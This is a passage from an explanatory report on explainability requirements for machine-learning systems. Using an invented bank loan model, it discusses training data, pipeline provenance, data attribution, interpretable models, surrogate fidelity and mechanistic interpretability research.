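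Treating training data as a separate explainable part may also count the same thing twice. If an auditor asks why a record has the label "defaulted", the answer is a rule that somebody applied in the pipeline, and if she asks which office supplied the record, that is traceability, which the 2022 table extends to training data. Often people want an explanation of the model's predictions rather than of the data. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025), for example, describes "data-centric" explanations as ones that analyse patterns in the training data to justify a model's predictions.

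However, the definition by Köhl and colleagues does not require the thing being explained to act or decide, so it can cover data. People explain maps, contracts and census tables, and an auditor can fail to understand where a set of loan records came from, what it covers or what its labels mean. The ICO's data explanation also covers what training data the organisation collected, where and how it collected them, who chose them and how it checked their quality. Paterakis and colleagues make data one of six components that need explaining. They divide the task into visualising the data, summarising them, showing how they relate to each other and assessing their quality. Their summaries describe what the data contain, such as how unevenly the labels are distributed, while existing documentation mostly records how they were collected.

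Moving the explainability requirements for data to the pipeline works only if the bank's pipeline produced the data. If the bank bought half its records from another lender, that lender decided what "defaulted" meant in those records. An auditor could understand every step the bank took and still misread half the labels.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can use such explanations. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, showed 27 people descriptions of the training data behind four imagined systems. The descriptions covered how the data were collected and labelled, the demographics of the people in them, known problems and recommended uses. Two systems, one that recommended bail decisions and one that recognised facial expressions, had data with obvious defects such as small or lopsided samples. The other two, one that recommended university admissions and one that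 recognised speakers, had fairly balanced data. Median trust was 26.5 with the defective data and 31 with the balanced data, on a scale from 6 to 42. In both cases, participants gave the explanations a median rating of 6 out of 7 for providing an idea of the data.

The difference in trust is hard to interpret because the defects always came with the same two systems, and people may simply trust a bail system less than a speech recogniser. The ratings are also self-reported, and nobody tested what people had understood. The interviews are more persuasive. Of the 27 people interviewed, 12 said that the demographic charts helped them see possible biases, including some with no background in machine learning. This suggests that the audience for training data can include non-specialists.

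The exclusion seems right if explainability means only internal mechanics, but wrong as a rule for specifications. A bank that follows the table literally could end up with no requirement that anybody understand its loan records. It should write a separate one, for instance that an auditor can work out from the documentation who supplied the records and what made a loan count as defaulted. Much of this information may already be in the bank's data requirements, which *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes as setting out sources, meanings, freshness and quality thresholds, each as a testable obligation on the pipeline. An explainability requirement also specifies who has to understand this information. The bank shouldn't count a description of its records as an explanation of why it refused someone a loan.

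### Four levels of explainability

A specification can also state how general an explanation must be. In *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, Bersani, Camilli and colleagues set out four levels, which they adapted from a European scheme for grading robots' abilities. Their example is a hospital ward where a robot and a nurse sometimes compete for the same medical kit.

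1. **None.** The system takes no account of anything that might need explaining.
2. **Recognition of need.** The system collects what an explanation would require. On the ward, sensors record positions, speeds and the robot's battery charge, in terms that the staff can interpret, at the moment the competition takes place.
3. **Local.** The system explains one event in its particular circumstances, as a sum of the effects of the recorded factors. The nurse learns that the robot's speed is what most reduces her chances this time.
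4. **Global.** The system explains how changes in the factors affect the outcome on average. A doctor learns which of his habits, such as walking fast, make the robot's missions less likely to succeed.

The second level is easy to overlook because nobody receives an explanation there. But if the bank stores only the word "refused" and later replaces the model, it can't reconstruct why the applicant got 0.31, however good its explanation software is. Bersani and colleagues also distinguish systems in which several agents each have a partial view. The bank is an example because the credit model, the letter-writing program and the loan officer each have different information about the decision.

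Levels and scopes can be combined, as in the table below. Each cell has one invented question that the bank might have to answer. The lowest level has no column because a system at that level gives no way to answer such questions.

| Scope | Recognition of need | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Did we record who supplied each loan record? | Why does this old loan have the label "defaulted"? | Which kinds of borrower are rare in the records? |
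| Pipeline | Did we log every cleaning step and setting? | Why did the cleaning step drop this record? | How would a stricter definition of default change the models we train? |
| Model | Did we keep the version in use that day? | How does the prediction change for people with figures close to hers? | How does predicted risk change with debt ratio across all applicants? |
| Results | Did we store her four inputs and the 0.31? | Which of her figures pushed the prediction above 0.25? | What do refused applicants usually have in common? |
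| Whole system | Did we log what staff and software did with her application? | Why did she get a refusal after the loan officer had recommended approval? | When do loan officers overrule the model? |

Bersani and colleagues wrote the scheme for systems in operation, so the first two rows extend it beyond its original use. The two divisions also overlap, because people who ask about a result usually want a local explanation, while people who ask about a model usually want a global one.

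A higher level is not always better. The requirements for the global level include the recording and measuring from the lower levels, but apparently not the duty to compute a local explanation. A bank could therefore reach the top level by publishing average effects and never explain a single refusal. Bersani and colleagues let the audience set a minimum quality for each explanation, but an applicant who needs a local explanation gains little from an excellent global one.

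### Why explaining one part does not explain another

A simplified version of the bank's model shows how different the model and its results can be. Suppose the model refuses anyone with three or more missed payments, and anyone with both a debt ratio above 0.5 and an income below 35,000. It does not use years employed.

A loan applicant has missed three payments, and the model would refuse her whatever her other figures were. Her missed payments are therefore a local sufficient reason, which *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines as a set of inputs that, when held at their actual values, keeps the output the same however the other inputs vary. A global sufficient reason is a set that does this for every possible applicant. For this model, that set is missed payments, debt ratio and income.

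The explanation the applicant received, "three missed payments were enough", is true and complete for her refusal. But an auditor can't learn the second half of the rule from it, or from a thousand letters to people refused for the same reason. The auditor's finding that the model uses three inputs and ignores years employed is also true, but the applicant can't learn from it which of the three counted against her.

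Neither local nor global explanations are always harder to produce. Bassan and colleagues studied how much computation it takes to find the smallest sufficient reason of each kind. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off, a computer can find the smallest local reason quickly, but no known method stays fast for the global one as the number of inputs grows. The reverse is true for decision trees. Both tasks are hard for neural networks, and the local one is harder, partly because a model has only one minimal global reason, while a single result can have an enormous number of minimal local ones.

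These are worst-case results for one form of explanation. They could matter to a lender whose model has hundreds of inputs, but with four inputs there are only 16 sets to check. They also cover only how hard an explanation is for a computer to find, and one that is found quickly may still confuse the person who reads it.

Data and models likewise need separate explanations. One of Anik and Bunt's participants noticed that most of the people in the admissions data came from Canada, and concluded that the model would favour Canadian students. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the data can't confirm it, because the developers might have corrected for the imbalance during training. Conversely, if the bank's model were a short decision tree, an auditor could follow every branch without discovering that the loan records omit the applicants the bank rejected, who never had a chance to repay.

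Some questions involve two parts of the system at once. Paterakis and colleagues mention the choice of a performance measure when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Suppose that 4% of the bank's past borrowers defaulted. A model that predicted repayment for everybody would be right 96% of the time but useless, so the developers had good reason not to judge their models by accuracy alone. An auditor who wants to know why they chose a different measure needs to understand both the data and the pipeline. If the data and the pipeline have separate requirements and separate documents, the documents might never explain that the developers chose the measure because defaults are rare.

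## Explaining the training pipeline

A training pipeline is explainable to developers and auditors if they can find out what each step did to the data and why the team chose the data, features, settings and model. Software can log most of what happened, but someone has to write down the reasons. Paterakis and colleagues call an account of the choices made before training "analysis setup explainability", and believe they are the first to describe it. They want these accounts to follow a standard format, like the model cards some developers publish about finished models.

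*CleanSurvival* (2025) reports that preprocessing, the cleaning and reshaping of data, can strongly affect both a model's performance and explanations of the model, but papers and code notebooks often document it poorly.

### Cleaning and labelling

Data cleaning often begins by dropping incomplete records. Suppose the bank has 10,000 old loans, 1,000 of them to self-employed people, and drops every loan with no recorded income (all figures invented). Income is harder to document for the self-employed, so this step removes 600 of their loans and 400 of everyone else's. Loans to the self-employed fall from 10% of the data to 4.4%, and inspecting the finished model would not show the change.

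*Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (2024) describes mlinspect, a library that can catch such shifts. It adds tracking code to an existing pipeline, follows rows from step to step, and checks how each step changes the proportions of sensitive groups. The bank still has to choose which groups to watch and decide whether a fall to 4.4% is acceptable. For a simpler form of inspection, the library described in *Julearn* (2023) has a function that runs the data up to any chosen step and stops there, so that a developer can look at the result.

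Developers can fill gaps in incomplete records with estimates, which is called imputation, instead of dropping the records. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared several imputation methods, from inserting the average to making more elaborate predictions. The choice of method changed the models' Shapley values, a popular form of feature attribution, and the method with the lowest prediction error didn't necessarily give the most accurate Shapley values. A bank that picks its imputation method purely on predictive performance could therefore end up with worse explanations.

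It also matters why the values are missing. If people with many missed payments tend to leave that question blank, inserting the average makes them look safer than they are. Paterakis and colleagues note that a statistical test can check whether values are missing completely at random, but that it is harder to tell whether the gaps depend on the missing values themselves. The developers have to make a judgement about this, and they should record it.

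According to Paterakis and colleagues, wrong labels can substantially reduce performance, particularly when they affect more than 20% of the training data. Developers often look for wrong labels by training a model and examining the cases it gets wrong, and they usually delete the ones they suspect are mislabeled. Some of those cases may be correct but unusual, such as a borrower with a high income who defaulted. If the bank keeps no list of deletions, an auditor can't tell whether the developers removed errors or accurate but inconvenient records.

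### When features merge

Developers then turn the cleaned data into features, and this step can make a simple model surprisingly hard to explain. Suppose they standardise debt ratio and missed payments, expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. In this invented example, the average debt ratio is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the average number of missed payments is 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The refused applicant's debt ratio of 0.45 becomes 1.5, and her three missed payments become 2. The developers then merge the two:

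component = 0.6 × debt + 0.8 × missed

Her component is 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5. If the model is linear and gives the component a weight of 2, anyone can map it back to the original features:

2 × (0.6 × debt + 0.8 × missed) = 1.2 × debt + 1.6 × missed

One more missed payment adds 1.6 to any applicant's risk score, which the model converts into a probability. A 0.10 rise in debt ratio adds 1.2.

A non-linear model has no such fixed weights. Suppose it adds 4 points if the component is above 2 and nothing otherwise.

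| Applicant (invented) | Component | Linear score | Non-linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio 0.45, three missed payments | 2.5 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Debt ratio 0.45, two missed payments | 1.7 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Debt ratio 0.30, three missed payments | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Debt ratio 0.30, two missed payments | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |

In the linear model, one fewer missed payment lowers the score by 1.6 at either debt ratio. In the non-linear model, it lowers the score by 4 at a debt ratio of 0.45 but does not change it at 0.30, so no single weight for missed payments would be correct for both applicants.

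Developers can still explain individual results in terms of the original features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats preprocessing and model as a single function, g(T(x)), where x is the original input, T the preprocessing and g the model. The explanation method works on x and the final output, so it credits debt ratio and missed payments separately even though the model receives only their mixture. Mapping an explanation back from the components is less reliable. *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* (2025) discusses neural networks that use components from principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces features with weighted sums. The mapping requires the table of weights, and its quality depends on how much information the components preserve.

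Merging also removes distinctions between applicants. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.70 and one missed payment has a component of 2.4, as does an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.30 and four missed payments. If their other figures match, any model that uses this component must give them the same prediction. An auditor who studies only the model won't see this, because the two applicants' data were already identical when they reached the model.

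The bank therefore needs to require that explanations use terms their audience knows. "Your component was 2.5" would explain nothing to the applicant. An auditor could use the component, but only if the record gives the formula.

### Interpretable features

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that models are "only as interpretable as their features". One of their projects gave child welfare screeners a risk score from a linear model with more than 400 features, and each feature's contribution to the score. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features, not the model or the type of explanation. People had selected the features by hand and named them in ordinary English, but they included items such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

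These lessons come from the researchers' own projects in five fields, without a controlled comparison, but the literature contains little stronger evidence. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features. Only 30 defined them, even briefly, or gave a way to measure them, and only one directly measured interpretability with users.

They propose more specific properties, and four of them are particularly useful to the bank:

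- **Readable:** the name uses words or codes the audience knows. "x12" fails, and so does an unexplained PCA component.
- **Understandable:** the feature refers to something people can reason about. The logarithm of income is readable but probably not understandable to most applicants.
- **Trackable:** people can connect the value to the raw data behind it, and can see whether it is real or imputed. Satellite monitors in one project were confused when a chart did not mark the imputed values.
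- **Simulatable:** people know enough to recompute the value from the raw data. "Payment behaviour over time" might be trackable, but nobody could recompute it without the formula. (This concerns one feature, whereas the simulatability of a model concerns its predictions.)

Many transformations can be undone for an explanation, for instance by converting a standardised debt ratio of 1.5 back to its original value of 0.45. Zytek and colleagues complain that common software libraries convert features into the form a model needs but lack functions for converting them back.

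Friendlier features can also hide information. Zytek and colleagues imagine a developer who hides the effect of race on a crime prediction by including it in a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors". The bank could similarly name its component "repayment strain", which is easy to read but conceals how much of the strain is debt. Auditors should be able to see both the friendlier features and the ones the model uses.

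### Automated model search

Developers can leave the choice of settings, and even of the whole pipeline, to automated machine learning (AutoML), software that tries many candidates and keeps the best. *XAutoML* (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2022) describes such software as a black box to its users that creates another black box. The candidates tend to differ greatly but perform about equally well, so having the highest score is a weak justification to give an auditor who asks why a bank uses a particular pipeline. Limiting the search to interpretable models would still leave the preprocessing unexplained.

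Zöller and colleagues asked 36 domain experts, data scientists and AutoML researchers what they needed to know, then built a visual tool that shows the AutoML search, the candidate pipelines and explanations of individual models. In a user study, participants understood the search and the resulting pipelines significantly better with the tool. The participants came from the same groups consulted for its design, so auditors with other questions might benefit less.

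*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors, to measure how much each setting contributed to the improvement over a default configuration. In an invented example, the default settings score 0.80 on some quality measure. Changing only the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the model makes at each training step, gives 0.84. Changing only the depth of the decision trees gives 0.83, and changing both gives 0.85. The learning rate adds 0.04 if it changes first and 0.02 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 0.03. Tree depth adds 0.03 if it changes first and 0.01 if it changes second, so its share is 0.02. The two shares add up to the total gain of 0.05.

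Wever and colleagues also calculate how much each setting could have contributed with the best possible tuning. For one language model, most of the actual gain came from the learning rate, but tuning another setting, momentum, could have achieved about as much. An auditor who saw only the actual gains might wrongly conclude that only the learning rate mattered, when it was just the setting the search happened to tune. The method also exposed the flaws in two search programs that the researchers had deliberately handicapped, including one that could not adjust the most important setting. The method does not yet cover complete pipelines.

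*A Reproducible Log-Driven AutoML Framework for Interpretable Pipeline Optimization* (2026) compares pipeline components in healthcare risk prediction. For each option, such as one imputation method, it averages the performance of every logged pipeline that used it. The gap between a component's highest and lowest averages indicates how much that component matters. The result is easy to read, but an imputation method that helps one type of model and harms another could appear to make no difference.

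A setting's importance can also depend on whether the goal is accuracy, efficiency or fairness, according to work cited in *Explaining AutoClustering* (2026). The bank's record should therefore name the goal of the search. It should also explain why the developers allowed some types of model and excluded others, since their reasons can't be found by analysing the search results.

### Provenance records

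Provenance is the recorded origin and history of data and models. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) use it to break a vague requirement into ones that a tester can check, such as "the pipeline shall save the preprocessing steps". They list what to save, including data sources, rules for excluding records, labels and who assigned them, selected features, settings, code and software versions. For many steps they ask for a person and a date but not a reason, so an auditor could learn who excluded 1,000 loan records and when, but not why.

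They tried the approach on a simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Following the saved record, they removed empty values, standardised the input and calculated the line in Microsoft Excel, and got the same function as the original code. They could not rebuild a second model, a classifier, this way, and instead saved counterfactual explanations to show how changes in inputs such as age and education affected its predictions. They count the requirement as met in both cases, which seems generous for the classifier because nobody tested whether the explanations helped anyone understand it. The recording tool had no proper place for preprocessing steps, so they had to store these as model parameters.

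Many records are too coarse to answer an auditor's questions. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) finds that some earlier tools mainly record which machine-learning libraries the code called, while others record only which datasets and transformations it used. An auditor needs a record of individual rows to find out why a particular loan is missing. Lester, the system in *Messy Code Makes Managing ML Pipelines Difficult?* (2024), uses the language model GPT-4 to rewrite disorganised pipeline code so that software can track rows and columns through it. If the bank used Lester, it should be able to see that the merged component came from debt ratio and missed payments. The bank would have to check that the rewritten code does the same thing as the original.

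### Tracing a model back to its source records

Provenance can connect a loan record to a row of training data, but it cannot show what the model learned from that row. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) observes that existing systems reveal little about how individual samples were used in training. Data attribution is meant to fill this gap by estimating how much each training record contributed to a model's behaviour or quality.

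Most such methods score the rows that enter training, although the errors usually occur earlier, in the source data. Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over Machine Learning Pipelines*, present a method called Datascope that scores the source records themselves. A record's Shapley value is the average change in the model's quality when that record joins different subsets of the data. Calculating this exactly would mean running the pipeline and retraining the model for every possible subset, so Datascope takes three shortcuts:

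1. It uses provenance to work out which prepared rows depend on which source records, without rerunning the pipeline.
2. Some steps, such as standardising, use an average over all records, so removing one record slightly changes every row. Datascope ignores this and keeps the original average.
3. It replaces the real model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts by a vote among the most similar training rows and allows a much faster calculation.

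Karlaš and colleagues examined about 500,000 pipelines from Microsoft and found that the first two shortcuts suited the vast majority. In one experiment, they compared Datascope with an established method that retrains the model on random subsets. They used census data to predict income, made half the labels wrong, and repaired records in the order each method recommended. Datascope did about as well as the established method and took 1.52 seconds, against 611 seconds for 100 rounds of the other. Repairs that improved accuracy did not always improve fairness. A bank's data would hopefully contain far fewer errors, and those errors would probably be less random.

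Datascope mainly explains a model's overall quality, but it calculates each score by adding up contributions to individual test cases. In principle, the bank could therefore list the old loans that most helped or harmed the prediction for one borrower. To do this, the bank would need to know whether that borrower repaid, and it never finds this out for applicants it refused.

Later work has extended data attribution to other systems. *Scalable Data Debugging for Neighborhood-based Recommendation with Data Shapley Values* (Kersbergen, Sprangers and colleagues, 2025) looks for harmful records in the data behind product recommendations. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) traces behaviour to stages of training instead of single examples, and recommends using the results as only one part of an audit.

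Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, gives a good reason for that caution. He used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts at a task, to teach a small language model a behaviour with a known cause. He then checked whether attribution methods could identify the attempts that caused it. A crude ranking by the size of each training step's update signal, which ignored the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and matched or beat the best purpose-built method in two of three training runs. Results for individual attempts also changed from run to run once he controlled for how fluent the text was. A loan model is very different, but the bank could run a similar test by planting some wrong labels and checking whether its attribution method finds them more reliably than a crude ranking does.

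### Measuring whether a pipeline is explainable

There are few accepted measures for pipelines. In 2024, Habibullah and colleagues were still identifying ways to measure qualities such as maintainability for separate parts of a machine-learning system. The bank could start with three measures of its own.

The easiest measure is the share of model inputs that an auditor can trace to a named source. If the model uses three inputs (the merged component, income and years employed) and the record gives no source for years employed, the share is two out of three. This measure treats all inputs as equally important, though the untraced one might account for most refusals. It also counts an input as traced even if the named source supplied wrong figures.

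The bank could also measure the share of pipeline steps with a recorded reason. Developers can raise this figure by writing "standard practice" for every step, so a reason should count only if it includes an alternative and the team's grounds for rejecting it. A reviewer would have to read at least a sample of the reasons to check this.

The most demanding measure is whether an outsider can rebuild the model from the record without the developers' help. The bank would compare both models' predictions for the same applicants and decide in advance how much difference to accept, because training often involves chance. The outsider would also need access to confidential loan data. A successful rebuild is good evidence that the record is complete, but someone can run a script without understanding it. The bank should therefore also ask the outsider questions, such as how the share of self-employed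 borrowers would have changed if the developers had filled in missing incomes instead of dropping those loans.

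## Explaining the trained model

An outsider who has rebuilt the bank's model from its pipeline records may still not know how it treats applicants. For that she needs a global explanation, which covers how the model behaves over all possible inputs, not just why one applicant got 0.31.

The auditor can't do this by reading through the model's outputs, because there are too many possible applicants. If the bank records income in steps of 1,000 up to 200,000, debt ratio in steps of 0.01 up to 1, employment up to 40 years and missed payments up to ten, there are about 8 million. The bank can either use an interpretable model, which is short enough to read, or keep a complicated model and give the auditor a shorter description of it. A separate description can be wrong, so the bank has to measure how often it is. This isn't necessary with an interpretable model, because the auditor reads the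 model itself.

### Trees, points and curves

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds an output. The simplified refusal rule from earlier fits into a tree with four leaves (the probabilities are invented).

| Missed payments | Debt ratio | Income | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | any | any | 0.31 | refuse |
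| 0 to 2 | 0.5 or less | any | 0.06 | approve |
| 0 to 2 | above 0.5 | 35,000 or more | 0.15 | approve |
| 0 to 2 | above 0.5 | below 35,000 | 0.28 | refuse |

An auditor can read the whole tree in a minute. *Explainable Software Analytics* (Dam, Tran and Ghose, 2018), which concerns models that predict things like software defects, adds that a tree's layout shows which inputs matter most, since these tend to be near the top. The drawback is that a small change in an input can sharply change a tree's prediction. For someone with a high debt ratio, the prediction is 0.28 at an income of 34,999 and 0.15 at 35,000.

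A scoring system gives points for each risk factor and adds them up. Suppose the bank gives two points for each missed payment, two for a debt ratio above 0.40, one for an income below 35,000 and one for less than three years in work, and refuses anyone with eight points or more. The refused applicant has 6 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10 points. A loan officer can work this out in her head. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) mentions point systems that people can memorise.

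An additive model replaces the points with one curve per input:

score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt ratio) + f₃(years employed) + f₄(missed payments)

Here b is a starting value, and training determines the shape of each curve f. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, a standard formula converts the score into a probability:

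probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

With invented curves, the refused applicant's score is −2.20 + 0.15 + 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.80 = −0.80, which corresponds to a probability of 0.31. The 0.80 is the height of the missed-payments curve at three. If the curve's height at two is 0.35, a third missed payment adds 0.45 to an applicant's score, whatever their other figures. The effect on the probability depends on the rest of the score. The third missed payment raises this applicant's probability from 0.22 to 0.31, but raises that of someone with a score of −4 only from about 0.02 to 0.03. An auditor reading the four curves therefore needs to know that they show contributions to the score rather than the probability.

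The additive model can't reproduce the tree's rule that a high debt ratio leads to refusal only when income is low, because that rule depends on two inputs at once. Developers can add a term for the pair, but the auditor then has to read a surface instead of a curve.

Even a linear model's weights can mislead when read one at a time. Dam and colleagues point out that a measure of a program's complexity may be positively or negatively associated with defects, depending on whether the model also includes the program's length. Similarly, if the bank's model includes income, its weight for years employed could have an unexpected sign. The weight shows what an extra year adds when the other inputs stay fixed, not how people with long careers compare with everyone else.

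### Measures of size and simulatability

Size is the easiest property to measure. Dam and colleagues list the number of parameters in a linear model, the number of rules in a rule list, and the depth, width and number of nodes of a tree. Sparsity is how few of the available inputs or terms a model uses. The bank's tree has four leaves and uses three of the four inputs.

The right way to measure a model's size depends on the audience. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions on each path can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. A loan officer who follows one application through it answers only ten questions, but an auditor who wants to know the whole model has to read all 1,024 leaves. Limiting the depth therefore helps the loan officer, but the auditor needs a limit on the number of leaves. Counting terms can also understate a model's size, since an additive model with four terms might have curves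 with 50 steps each, or 200 numbers in total.

A model's size also doesn't reflect whether people understand its features. A four-leaf tree built on the merged component from the pipeline would be small, but few applicants could understand it. Dam and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which 100 non-experts found larger trees and rule lists more understandable than smaller ones. Perhaps very short models leave out factors that people expect to see. A size limit can rule out models that are far too large to understand, but meeting the limit doesn't show that anyone understands a model.

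Simulatability is closer to what the bank wants to know. The tester lets someone study the model, shows her new inputs and asks what the model will output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, subtract what people can do without help:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

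The subtraction matters for lending. If the bank approves 900 of every 1,000 applicants, someone who always answers "approved" is right 90% of the time. The bank should test people on equal numbers of approvals and refusals, so that this strategy scores only 50%.

### What people do with a model they can read

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants in the US to find out what people gain from an interpretable model. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first three experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to a model with two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and either showed them its weights (a "clear" model) or hid them (a "black box"). The two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments, so any differences in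 behaviour on those apartments came from the presentation.

| Experiment | People recruited | What was new | Correcting the model on unusual apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Worse with clear models on one of two apartments |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to typical US prices | Worse with clear models on one of two apartments |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before they saw the model | No significant difference |
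| 4 | 800 | Two-input models only; half the people got warnings about unusual apartments | Worse with clear models without the warning, no significant difference with it |

In the first experiment, each group had about 250 people, including one group that had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The clear two-input model was simple:

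price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

People who saw this formula were significantly better at guessing the model's predictions than everyone else. But the clear eight-input model was harder to simulate than any other, including the black boxes. The second experiment gave the same results. Showing people a model's weights can therefore make it harder to simulate if there are too many weights, although this finding comes from an unplanned analysis.

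People could simulate the clear two-input model, but on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did. They would have done better to follow the model, because their own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's.

The more worrying result for a bank is that people who could see the model's weights corrected a badly wrong prediction less than people who couldn't. The prediction was for the last apartment in the first experiment, an invented one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high because the formula doesn't account for how odd it is to have three bathrooms and one bedroom. There was no such difference between the groups for a milder case, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

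Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people studying the model's weights are overloaded with information and overlook what is strange about the apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, since the disadvantage of clear models essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the message would also help people who had missed the oddity for any other reason. The researchers tested only linear price models on members of the public, and loan officers might do better with a model of something they know well.

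Reading a model can still reveal its flaws. The researchers designed the unusual apartments by looking at the weights and noticing that $350,000 per bathroom was too much. An auditor with several days could examine the bank's scoring system in the same way. A loan officer with a queue of applications is more like the participants, so the bank shouldn't assume that she will catch mistakes because the model is readable. The bank could ask her to write down her own assessment before she sees the prediction, and warn her when an application is unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest both measures but did not test them in real workplaces.

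Asking a loan officer for her own assessment may work less well once she has memorised the scoring system, because she may repeat the model's judgement instead of checking it. In a pilot for the third experiment, people with the clear two-input model made first estimates that were closer to its predictions, which they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the weights from earlier apartments.

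### Surrogate models

If the bank keeps a complicated model, its developers can train a simple stand-in, known as a surrogate, to imitate it:

1. They run the model on many applicants and record whether it approves or refuses each one.
2. They train a short decision tree to reproduce those decisions. The tree learns what the model decided and not who repaid.
3. They compare the tree with the model on applicants they did not use in training.

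Dam and colleagues describe a related method, "mimic learning", in which a complex "teacher" network guides the training of a simpler "student". If the student is also a neural network, it can still be hard to understand, so developers who want an explanation need to choose a type of student that the audience can follow.

Surrogate fidelity is the share of applicants for whom the surrogate and the model give the same decision. In an invented test on 1,000 applicants, the model approves 900 and refuses 100, and the surrogate produces the following results.

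| | Surrogate approves | Surrogate refuses | Total | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 890 | 10 | 900 | 98.9% |
| Model refuses | 40 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| All applicants | 930 | 70 | 1,000 | 95% |

Despite its 95% fidelity, the surrogate predicts approval for 40 of the 100 people the bank refuses. It could therefore mislead an auditor who relied on it to learn why the bank turns people down.

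Overall fidelity hides the problem because it weights each group by its size: 0.9 × 98.9% + 0.1 × 60% = 95%. The worst case is that every disagreement falls on a refusal. If T is the overall fidelity and r is the share of applicants the model refuses, then:

fidelity on refusals ≥ 1 − (1 − T) / r

With an overall threshold of T = 0.95 and a refusal rate of r = 0.1, the surrogate is guaranteed to be right about only 50% of refusals. If the bank refused 5% of applicants, a surrogate could reach 95% overall and be wrong about every refusal. With one applicant in ten refused, the bank would have to require 99% overall to guarantee 90% on refusals, and that could reject a surrogate that is good enough for both groups. It makes more sense to set separate thresholds for approvals and refusals.

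The same argument applies to groups of people. The 40 refusals that the surrogate misses could all be of self-employed applicants whom the model treats more harshly than others. The bank should therefore choose in advance which groups matter, and measure fidelity on approvals and on refusals within each group.

Small groups make the measurements uncertain. With 60 agreements out of 100 refusals, the true rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 69%. The developers can run the model on as many applicants as they like, since they don't need to know who repaid. They can collect more refusals from older applications or invent applicants, although invented ones may have combinations of figures that no real person has.

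Even with high fidelity in every group, the surrogate and the model may rely on different features. Suppose the applicants in the test with debt ratios above 0.5 are exactly those who have been in their jobs for less than a year. If the model rejects people for high debt and the surrogate rejects them for short employment, the two agree on everyone. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the bank penalises people for changing jobs. The developers can catch this by changing only the years employed and seeing that the model's output stays the same. They should also repeat the fidelity test when the mix of applicants changes, because high debt and short employment may no longer coincide.

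A larger surrogate will usually agree with the model more often, but fewer people will be able to read it. The bank therefore has to set the surrogate's size limit and fidelity thresholds together. If no tree with, say, eight leaves can meet the thresholds, the auditor has no adequate short account of the model, and the bank has a good reason to consider an interpretable model instead.

### Large neural networks

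A bank might want a language model to assess applications using letters and bank statements. A short decision tree is a poor surrogate for such a model because free text doesn't come as a fixed list of inputs. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain large neural networks, including language models, by studying their internal computations and changing them to see what happens. Researchers look for internal features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, and for circuits, which are connected parts of the network that together produce a behaviour.

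In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons in such a model usually serve several unrelated functions, so the team built a replacement model with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They then traced which features influenced which others for a given text. When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which in turn contributed to the answer. The team checked this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating ones for California, which changed the answer to "Sacramento".

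This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, although a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin operated alongside it. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model is itself an imperfect surrogate, so a mechanism found in it might not exist in the original.

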